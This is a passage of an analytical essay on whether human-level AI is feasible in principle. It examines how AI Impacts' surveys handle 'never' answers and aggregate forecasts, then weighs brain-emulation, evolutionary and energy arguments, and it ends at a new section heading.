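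The HLMI question also included the instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a condition Müller and Bostrom had used too. This excludes catastrophes that would end research, but it is less clear whether it excludes a political decision to stop. A respondent who expected governments to ban advanced AI could treat the ban as a disruption to science and ignore it, or treat it as ordinary policy and give later dates.

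AI Impacts avoided this ambiguity when it asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. A task counted as feasible if a well-funded leading lab could build a system to do it in under a year, and respondents had to ignore whether any lab would want to. The HLMI question has no such instruction and asks only in how many years HLMI will have a given probability of "existing".

Even so, these instructions remove most social obstacles from the question. Respondents who give a late date for HLMI should mainly doubt that machines can do all the work, or do it cheaply enough. That makes the question a better guide to beliefs about feasibility than a plain forecast of what will happen. The resulting forecast, however, depends heavily on how AI Impacts combines the answers.

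### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents name the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half give the probability that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL the longest period is 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake, and AI Impacts kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable.)

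Either way, each person supplies three points, and each point pairs a number of years t with a probability p. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the calculation that follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx. The number k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is the total area under x^(k−1) e^(−x), so dividing by it makes the curve level off at exactly 1.
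2. Choose k and θ so that the squared errors, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², add up to as little as possible.
3. Average the heights of all n curves at each year: G(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. Find the year in which G(t) reaches 50%. This is the headline date.

However low a respondent's probabilities are, the integral in step 1 eventually covers the whole area, so F(t) approaches 1. The average of these curves therefore also approaches 1. In effect, AI Impacts sets the eventual probability q to 1 for every respondent, including any who think HLMI is impossible.

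A hypothetical respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. A gamma curve with k = 1 fits these answers almost perfectly, because they amount to a 10% chance in each decade if HLMI hasn't already arrived. The curve reaches 50% after about 66 years and 90% after about 219. But the respondent gave no opinion beyond 40 years. She may think that researchers will either succeed in the next half-century or discover that it can't be done, and put q at 0.4. The fitted curve would then give her a median date of about 66 years, even though she thinks the chance of HLMI ever arriving is below 50%.

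How much the rise towards 1 affects the headline date depends on how far away that date is. In 2023, the HLMI date of 2047 was 24 years off, well inside the 40 years the question covered. Someone with a low q gives low probabilities for every period, so the answers for those years already include doubts about feasibility. The rise towards 1 comes later and probably has little effect on the 2047 date.

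The FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away at the time of the survey. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods were asked about 50 years at most, and Adamczewski reports that their average answer for that period was about 25%. For this half of the sample, any rise beyond that comes from the formula. If enough of them thought that full automation would never be feasible, their average probability might never reach 50%.

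### How many people wrote "never"

The questionnaire asked for numbers and had no box for "never", but some people typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. In 2022, AI Impacts replaced these words with the latest date that any other respondent had given. In 2023 it replaced them with 100,000,000 years, and Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the size of this number. AI Impacts also excluded incomplete answers, so anyone who left the 90% space blank because no year seemed right was not counted for that question.

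Adamczewski's tables make it possible to estimate how many people wrote "never" in 2023. They give the average number of years for each question, and the averages are so large that they evidently include the "never" answers, which were coded as 100,000,000 years. Among the 875 people who named years for HLMI, one such answer raises the average by about 114,000 years. The average for a 50% chance was roughly 1,300 years, so nobody in the analysed group can have answered "never" to that question. The average for a 90% chance was 457,000 years, which is what four "never" answers, or 0.5% of the group, would produce. The same method gives upper limits for FAOL of 0.5% at the 10% mark, 0.8% at the 50% mark and 1% at the 90% mark.

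In Müller and Bostrom's poll, by contrast, 4.1% ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI and 16.5% for a 90% chance. AI Impacts' definition is harder to meet, so if anything it should have attracted more "never" answers. The two samples differ, and AI progressed a great deal in the ten years between them, but the lack of a "never" box probably explains part of the difference, since people given a space for a number tend to fill it in. At least 15% of those who named years for FAOL put a 90% chance of it 500 or more years away.

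Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods could not answer "never", and the closest answer available was 0% for every period. At least 15% of them gave full automation a 0% chance within 50 years, but this group could include both people who think it is impossible and people who expect it in 2100.

### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with four changes. He pooled the questions on HLMI and FAOL, replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves, used the median of the curves instead of their mean, and showed how widely the respondents disagreed. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

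The flexible curves fix a problem that can distort respondents' doubts. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. When the fit is bad, it misses the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% one. In one case Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the doubt from 10% to 0.02%. He judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, though correcting them hardly changed the combined curve. His own curves pass through all three points, but they are still probability distributions over dates, so they too end at 100%.

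The choice between mean and median has a larger effect. Under AI Impacts' method, which takes the mean of individual curves, the FAOL curve passes 50% early in the next century but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. This late date results from averaging two groups with very different forecasts. Adamczewski found that for years such as 2080 and 2100, the probabilities form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The mean rises quickly while the optimists' curves are rising, then slowly for centuries until the pessimists' curves follow. On any timescale that matters to people now, the mean curve looks much like a forecast with q well below 1.

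A split like this also makes the 50% date unstable. Suppose 52 out of 100 respondents are sure of full automation by 2100, and the other 48 think it will take thousands of years if it ever comes. The average passes 50% before 2100. If three of the optimists change their minds, it passes 50% thousands of years later. A fairly small change in the balance of opinion might have been enough to move the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116 between 2022 and 2023.

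The median avoids the instability by taking the middle probability for each year. In the invented example, it reaches near certainty by 2100, and the 48 doubters have no influence on it. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and says he chose it for a convenient mathematical property. The range of answers shows some of what the median hides. For 2103, the middle half of answers ran from 25% to 100%, so a quarter of respondents gave full automation at most a 25% chance by then. We can't tell from the survey how many of that quarter think it will never be feasible.

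### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. A reason to think full automation impossible is therefore also a reason to think HLMI impossible. Yet in 2023 the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a larger share of sceptics in one group can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, and it was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

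One difference between the questions is that only the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) may therefore include the chance of a catastrophe. For that to explain the gap between the answers, respondents would have to think it more likely than not that a disaster would hold back AI for the next half-century. In Adamczewski's tables, the average probability of HLMI within 40 years is 54.6%, while the average for FAOL within 50 years is 24.7%. If disruption alone explained the difference, the chance of avoiding it could be no more than about 24.7/54.6, or 45%.

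The other difference, in what respondents were asked first, is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, they had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it too. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate has a concrete reason to give a late date for all jobs. Someone asked about "every task" may not think of any particular obstacle.

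In its question on full automation of labour (FAOL), AI Impacts also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, mistakenly describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain a long delay, and some respondents may have made the same mistake.

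Changing the form of the question can double the forecast wait. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents named years for a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for given periods. The survey also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Projecting that progress forwards gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the HLMI forecasts than to the 93 years for full automation.

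A forecast date is a poor measure of how much researchers doubt that human-level AI is feasible. In the 2023 survey, random parts of the same sample gave dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). A reader who saw only the later date might conclude that researchers have serious doubts, while one who saw only the earlier date might conclude that they have few. Most readers see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

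Changes from one survey to the next are better evidence, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. Between 2016 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 19 years earlier and the FAOL date 40 years earlier. Researchers have become more optimistic, but the dates don't show whether they now expect faster progress or have fewer doubts that the goal can be achieved. In 2023, only 7.6% of them said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

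### Questions that assume HLMI will exist

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he objected because some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will eventually be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

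Later in the survey, AI Impacts asks how much faster technology would advance after HLMI, whether machines would soon become vastly better than people at all professions, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. For each of these questions, it first tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The questions about dates do not include this assumption.

Someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance of HLMI can still reasonably answer a conditional question about what would probably follow from it. But someone who is sure that HLMI is impossible has no sensible answer, and the survey gives her no way to say so. The condition also matters when other people quote the results. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". If that respondent also thought there was a 60% chance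 that HLMI would be built, the chance of it being built and turning out extremely badly would be only 3%. Dietterich is right that readers can easily lose sight of this condition.

His objection doesn't apply to every question about catastrophe. AI Impacts also asked, without telling respondents to assume HLMI, for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answers were still 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

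Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later defence of the method, she mainly answers a different criticism, that people who dismiss the risks don't take part. She notes that the invitations did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. She knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for giving their reasons. Only 12 used it, and two of them declined because they expected such research to lead to calls to slow AI down and a focus on long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

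This is fairly good evidence that strong feelings about AI risk did not produce the 5% median. It doesn't show how many researchers think HLMI is impossible, or how they interpreted the questions that asked them to assume HLMI would exist. Adding a question about whether HLMI will ever be feasible would show how many think it impossible and let readers convert the conditional answers into unconditional ones.

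### Doubts about a method

In a 2025 survey for the AAAI's panel on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. "Scaling up" means building larger systems of the same general kind, with more data and computing power. People often cite this result in arguments about whether AGI is possible, but the question was about only one route to it. The 76% would include both a researcher who expected someone to find the missing idea within a year and one who thought that no idea could ever be enough.

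Surveys can get very different answers when they ask how AGI might be reached and whether it can be reached at all. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 online poll of 103 researchers, in which 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but only 3.9% said that it cannot be achieved.

Doubt about the route can still be a reason to lower q as well as to expect AGI later. How much lower q should be depends on how many other routes there are and how promising they look, and the AAAI figure doesn't measure either.

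### Where other forecasts put "never"

Metaculus is a website where volunteers post forecasts and revise them as news comes in. When a question asks for a date, they spread their probability over a range of years. If the range has an open upper end, they can also leave some probability for after the last year, which covers both "later than this" and "never". As long as that share stays below one half, the site can still publish an ordinary median date.

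*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a 2020 median of 2062 for the first general AI system. Grace and colleagues give a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Most of this shift probably reflects changed views about timing. But growing confidence that AGI will come at all, meaning a higher q, can also bring the median forward, even if F(t) stays the same.

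Computing-based models treat the matter differently. The best known is one that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, which estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Because nobody knows the true amount, the model uses a probability distribution over many possible amounts, with biological quantities such as the computation done by a human brain as reference points. It compares this distribution with the largest amount that anyone will be able and willing to pay for in each year:

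P(AI by year t) = P(computation required ≤ computation affordable in year t).

Such a curve doesn't have to approach 1. If growth in affordable computation eventually stops, any probability assigned to requirements above that limit becomes the probability that AGI is never built. The model can therefore represent the possibility that AGI will be too expensive. It is less suited to the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough, which forecasters have to add to the distribution of requirements by hand.

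*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* replaces some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the 2022 tournament, which gives probabilities of about 3%, 20% and 61% for three successive dates. It keeps her distribution for how much computation would be enough, so the 61% depends heavily on her view as well as the forecasters' views. Forecasters who thought her estimates far too low, or the whole approach mistaken, had no way to include that judgment in the result.

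Cotra's model put the median at 2052. Other models gave very different dates. Grace and colleagues list 2064 for one based on whole brain emulation and a year after 3000 for one based on the number of insights still needed. Even a median after 3000 implies at least an even chance that AGI will eventually arrive, so it doesn't mean that AGI is practically impossible.

Individual forecasters can explain how their forecasts account for their doubts. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The post explains that the remaining 25% allows for its author being "fundamentally wrong about everything" and for the view of some respected sceptics that progress will be much slower. The chance that AGI is impossible would presumably belong in the same 25%,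 but the post doesn't give it a number.

The same post separately estimates a 50% chance that adoption will take less than ten years, measured from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. It also praises the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, for some of the best modelling of how much AI could speed up its own development, but notes that even this group has low confidence in its results. That kind of uncertainty is about how quickly F(t) rises, so even a forecaster who models it carefully still needs a separate estimate of q.

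## Does physics allow a machine with human-level intelligence?

The best evidence that physics allows human-level intelligence is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. It is harder to say whether people could build a machine that matches it.

### The argument from the brain

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides the argument into three premises and a conclusion. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

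1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something stops us, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "emulate" to mean simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. The things that might stop us are disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention.

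Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ other than the brain seems to be one, and anyone who makes an exception for the brain has to hold that something nonphysical affects what it does. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical steers our behaviour in a way that a machine couldn't copy. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Landgrebe and Smith don't dispute the premise that the brain is a machine in this sense, since they describe their position as a version of strict materialism.

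The claim that we will be able to emulate the brain is much stronger than the claim that this is possible in principle, because it also covers feasibility and timing. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both denied that any computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to be a computer. Even a proof that no computer can match the brain would therefore leave open whether some other machine could. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he also believes they are physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too.

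Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object that an emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

Showing that AGI is possible in principle requires a weaker argument than predicting when it will arrive. The argument is that the brain is a physical system, that a computer can simulate such a system as accurately as necessary, and that an accurate enough simulation would perform as well as the brain. The second claim needs support from physics.

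### What a universal computer can simulate

In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that one simple idealised computer, the universal Turing machine, can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can compute. Their thesis is about procedures, such as long division, not physical objects. Deutsch (1985) proposed a physical version in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. This version, later called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

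"Perfectly" means that no experiment could distinguish the computer from the physical system. If someone prepares both in matching ways and then makes matching measurements, every possible result has the same probability in both. "Finite means" requires that at each step only a finite part of the machine changes, according to a finite rule, so that no single step needs infinite resources.

An ordinary digital computer can't meet this standard. In classical physics a particle can be at any point on a continuous line, and a line has more points than a computer has possible finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as we know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It could simulate ideal, completely isolated systems as accurately as we like, but not perfectly.

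The argument from the brain doesn't require an exact simulation, because no brain behaves exactly the same way twice. *Quantum gravity computers* points out that a classical computer can simulate any quantum system with a finite-dimensional state space to any accuracy, though this generally takes exponential time. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) also gives an exponential time for simulating a quantum computer on a Turing machine. If human thought depended on delicate quantum effects across the whole brain, an ordinary computer might be able to reproduce it in principle but take too long to be practical.

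Deutsch regards his principle as an empirical claim with the same standing as the conservation of energy. No experiment can refute it directly, because a universal computer has infinitely many possible programs and nobody can check that all of them fail to simulate a given physical system. But physicists could refute it indirectly by confirming a theory that contradicts it. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* says that some natural processes may need an infinite number of dimensions to describe, and that nobody had shown that a quantum computer, which has finitely many, can simulate all of them well. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues against Deutsch's claim that his principle underlies the Church-Turing thesis. If Deutsch is wrong about this, wide acceptance of the thesis is no reason to accept his principle.

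### What Landgrebe and Smith say in reply

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith give three replies to the argument. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that modern physics does not support, because the models of physics are incomplete and mostly suit artificial or idealised settings.

Of Landgrebe and Smith's three replies, only this one bears on whether human-level AI is possible at all. They are right that nobody has proved the principle, and Deutsch would agree. However, the argument from the brain needs only a small part of it. A computer would have to simulate brain tissue closely enough to reproduce what a person says and does, even if no computer could simulate a black hole. To rule that out, a critic would need evidence that thought depends on a physical process that computers can't even approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith name no such process.

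They also argue that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting conditions. In quantum mechanics the state of an isolated system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H describes the energy of the system and its interactions, and ħ is a constant of nature. To use this formula for a brain, we would need H and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. We would also have to describe the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or any means of measuring it.

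That is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but it concerns only feasibility, as Landgrebe and Smith accept. It also applies only if a simulation has to start from particles. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) compares a brain emulator with a program that imitates an old computer. Such a program usually reproduces the contents of the old machine's memory and how the machine processes them, but not the currents in its circuits. Similarly, a brain emulator might need only a database of the brain's components and the rules by which they change from moment to moment. Its builders wouldn't have to understand how these components produce intelligence.

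Even at this coarser level, nobody could measure the starting conditions exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. But real brains are noisy, and people still think coherently. If the model's errors are smaller than that noise, the emulation will behave in one of the ways the original brain might have. AGI doesn't require a copy of any particular person. An emulated mathematician might work on a different problem from the one the original would have chosen and still be just as good at mathematics.

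Landgrebe and Smith's remaining reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. It would follow a single path through a "non-ergodic" process, roughly one in which the history of a single case doesn't reveal the average over all cases. This is a good objection to forecasting the world by simulating a brain, but a weak objection to AGI, because a human brain also follows a single path and has no predictive model of everything it will meet. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can still respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation connected to cameras and microphones would respond to new events as the brain does, so it would have the same ability.

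### How far brain emulation has got

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can obtain a good enough model. Researchers who want to emulate a brain have to record its activity, map its structure and build a working model from the two. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found substantial advances in all three since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. But they still treat a validated emulation of a worm, a fly or a young fish as a future goal. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

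The cost of mapping a nervous system's wiring has fallen. The first complete map, of the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the map contains about 166,700 neurons.

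A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a whole mouse brain could take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and having people correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. According to the essay, the work could now be done in about five years for about $100 million, because researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, give each neuron its own colour and leave much of the checking to AI.

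At that price, mapping would cost about $1.40 per mouse neuron, or about $120 billion for the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The true figure could be far higher, since human neurons are larger and have more connections. That would be a reason to doubt that anyone will pay for the map, but it wouldn't be a reason to doubt that the map could be made.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strong the connections are or which molecules are involved. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Models still mostly leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Researchers have simulated networks approaching the size of the human brain, but with simplified neurons, and nobody knows which biological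 details an emulation can safely omit. If an emulation needed the state of individual molecules throughout the brain, Landgrebe and Smith's objection about missing information would be much stronger.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a fruit fly's brain and put it in control of a simulated body. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), an article on a Spanish website, describes the method. Each neuron in the model adds up the signals it receives and fires when they reach a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world, such as contact with food, into currents in particular sensory neurons. It also turns the activity of a few output neurons into movement, so that one controls walking speed and another extends the mouthparts. The virtual fly walks, eats and cleans itself.

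This is weak evidence that Eon has emulated a fly. The team decided how to translate the output neurons' activity into movement, and used a separate model to supply the visual signals. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the brain model was based on a 2024 paper, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, an emulation must produce behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. One way to test this would be to silence the same neuron in a real fly and in the model, and check whether both change in the same way.

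The known obstacles to emulation are all gaps in data, knowledge or money, not physical laws. But researchers have had the wiring map of a 302-neuron worm for decades and still lack a validated emulation of it. That is a good reason to doubt that human brain emulation is near, and some reason to doubt that it will ever be practical. It lowers q, the probability that AGI is ever built, less than it lowers the chance of emulation, because AGI could be built another way.

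### What evolution shows

Another of Chalmers's arguments doesn't depend on copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or any understanding of what it was making. Engineers have both, so if evolution could do it, we probably can too. The argument assumes that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", without divine help or extraordinary luck.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the possibility that human intelligence evolved by luck. It compares a scenario in which intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both scenarios, everyone able to ask how hard intelligence was to produce lives on a planet where it evolved. We may therefore learn very little about that difficulty from our own existence.

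This objection weakens only the inference that designing intelligence from scratch must be fairly easy because blind evolution produced it. Human-level intelligence is still possible in principle, since human brains exist, however lucky our ancestors were. The argument from emulation also stands, because someone who copies a brain does not have to repeat the search that first produced it.

How much it weakens that inference depends on a disputed question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You are one of these people and learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

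- The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone would see a number from 1 to 10 after heads, but only 1% of people would after tails. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101, or about 99%.
- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves a probability of 50%.

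On the self-indication assumption, we should strongly favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because it implies vastly more people like us. Almost no evidence could outweigh a factor of 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. On the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence for or against the hypothesis, so we have to look at other evidence.

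Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. So evolving from a simple nervous system to a clever animal probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But nervous systems evolved only once, so extraordinary luck could have been needed to produce them, or later to get from clever animals to human-level intelligence.

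The timing of our evolution is informative too. Call a step "hard" if it would take longer on average than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Earth took about 4.4 billion years to produce humans and would have stayed habitable for about 5.5 billion. Among similar planets where intelligence does evolve in time, the share where it evolves this early is

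(4.4/5.5)^n.

With seven hard steps, this is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With 100 hard steps, it would be about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The method can't show how hard each step was. A step that would normally take a trillion years leaves almost the same pattern as one that would take 20 billion years, because we only see the planets where it happened in time.

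Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the argument from evolution. Their conclusion seems fair for the period after nervous systems appeared, which probably matters most to engineers. But the argument also depends on engineers being able to find what evolution found.

### The brain's energy and computing budget

Physics also limits how much computing a given amount of energy can pay for. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 K, this is

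1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

The brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. The real number is probably much lower, since neurons also use energy to stay alive and move ions. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased very little could in theory use less energy per operation.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at that rate a 30-year-old's brain has done the equivalent of about 10^24 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly twenty times as many.

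The estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith thought that 10^13 operations a second might be enough, but also that 10^17 might be necessary, and he gave a small probability to more than 10^21. Thirty years at these three rates comes to about 10^22, 10^26 and 10^30 operations. The largest training runs have reached 10^26 but remain far below 10^30. The comparison also leaves out software, and a computer that performs 10^24 operations with the wrong program won't learn what a person learns in thirty years.

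It also leaves out evolution, which gave the newborn brain its structure and its ability to learn. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to repeat that process by brute force. They assume a computer would have to simulate a billion years of evolution within one year, with 10^25 neurons in all the world's animals at any time. This would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The total for the year is at least 3 × 10^38 operations, more than a hundred trillion times the 10^24 in Carlsmith's central case.

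Engineers could avoid much of this work, because evolution also had to develop immune systems and the chemistry of cells, and it often favoured traits other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they doubt that would make rerunning evolution practical. An AI designer may not need to rerun it, though. Each child inherits whatever evolution discovered about building brains through a genome that would fit in less than a gigabyte of computer memory, so the amount of design information may be fairly small, even if it took an enormous search to find.

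### Two arguments from energy and hardware

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that computers use far too much energy to produce superintelligence, and that even AGI may be impossible with today's chips. They reason that computers are orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, and that a superintelligence would have to surpass a whole population of humans rather than one. They conclude that it would need more energy than a highly industrialised country has available.

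As a rough test, the table applies Shulman and Bostrom's figures for simulating a single neuron to 86 billion neurons. The calculation assumes hardware as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts.

| Neuron model | Operations per second per neuron | Operations per second for a human brain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1,000 | 9 × 10^13 | about 60 watts |
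| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^17 | about 70 kilowatts |
| Detailed, with many compartments | 1.2–12 billion | 10^20–10^21 | about 70–700 megawatts |

These figures are optimistic, and the true power could easily be ten times higher. They assume that the chips run at full speed, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. The figures also leave out the energy for cooling, and a realistic simulation may need more precise arithmetic.

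Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion holds for the most detailed model and a large population. A million brains modeled in that detail would use 70 to 700 terawatts, while the whole world uses about 20 on average. But one such brain would need no more than a large power station can supply, and a million of the simplest ones would need only 60 megawatts. The argument shows that one way of building a superintelligence would take an enormous amount of energy, but it can't rule out human-level intelligence on energy grounds, because the human brain runs on 20 watts. Stiefel and Coggan also allow that new technologies, including ones that imitate biology, might solve the problem.

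Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on running large AI models with less hardware, bases a similar conclusion on the progress of chips. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 blog post, he argues that computation is a physical process and that moving data between memory and processor takes up a large share of its resources. He says that chip designers have already made most of the big improvements, while each further gain in AI performance takes exponentially more resources. He expected scaling to continue for only another year or two.

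If he is right, the trend toward cheaper computing power will end. That matters for timing, because many forecasts assume the trend will continue. It can also lower q. For example, if the largest training run anyone can ever afford is 10^28 operations, and a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI needs more, her q can't be higher than 70%.

But it is much harder to show that the limit is permanent. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. Even if each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the minimum energy under Landauer's limit would be 3 × 10^-18 joules, less than 1/200,000 of what the H100 uses. Chips may never get close to that minimum, and Dettmers may be right that the next improvements will be small and expensive. Even so, his argument gives little reason to doubt AGI to anyone who accepts Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, because a single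 H100 already performs that many.

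## Do theorems about logic and computability rule out AGI?

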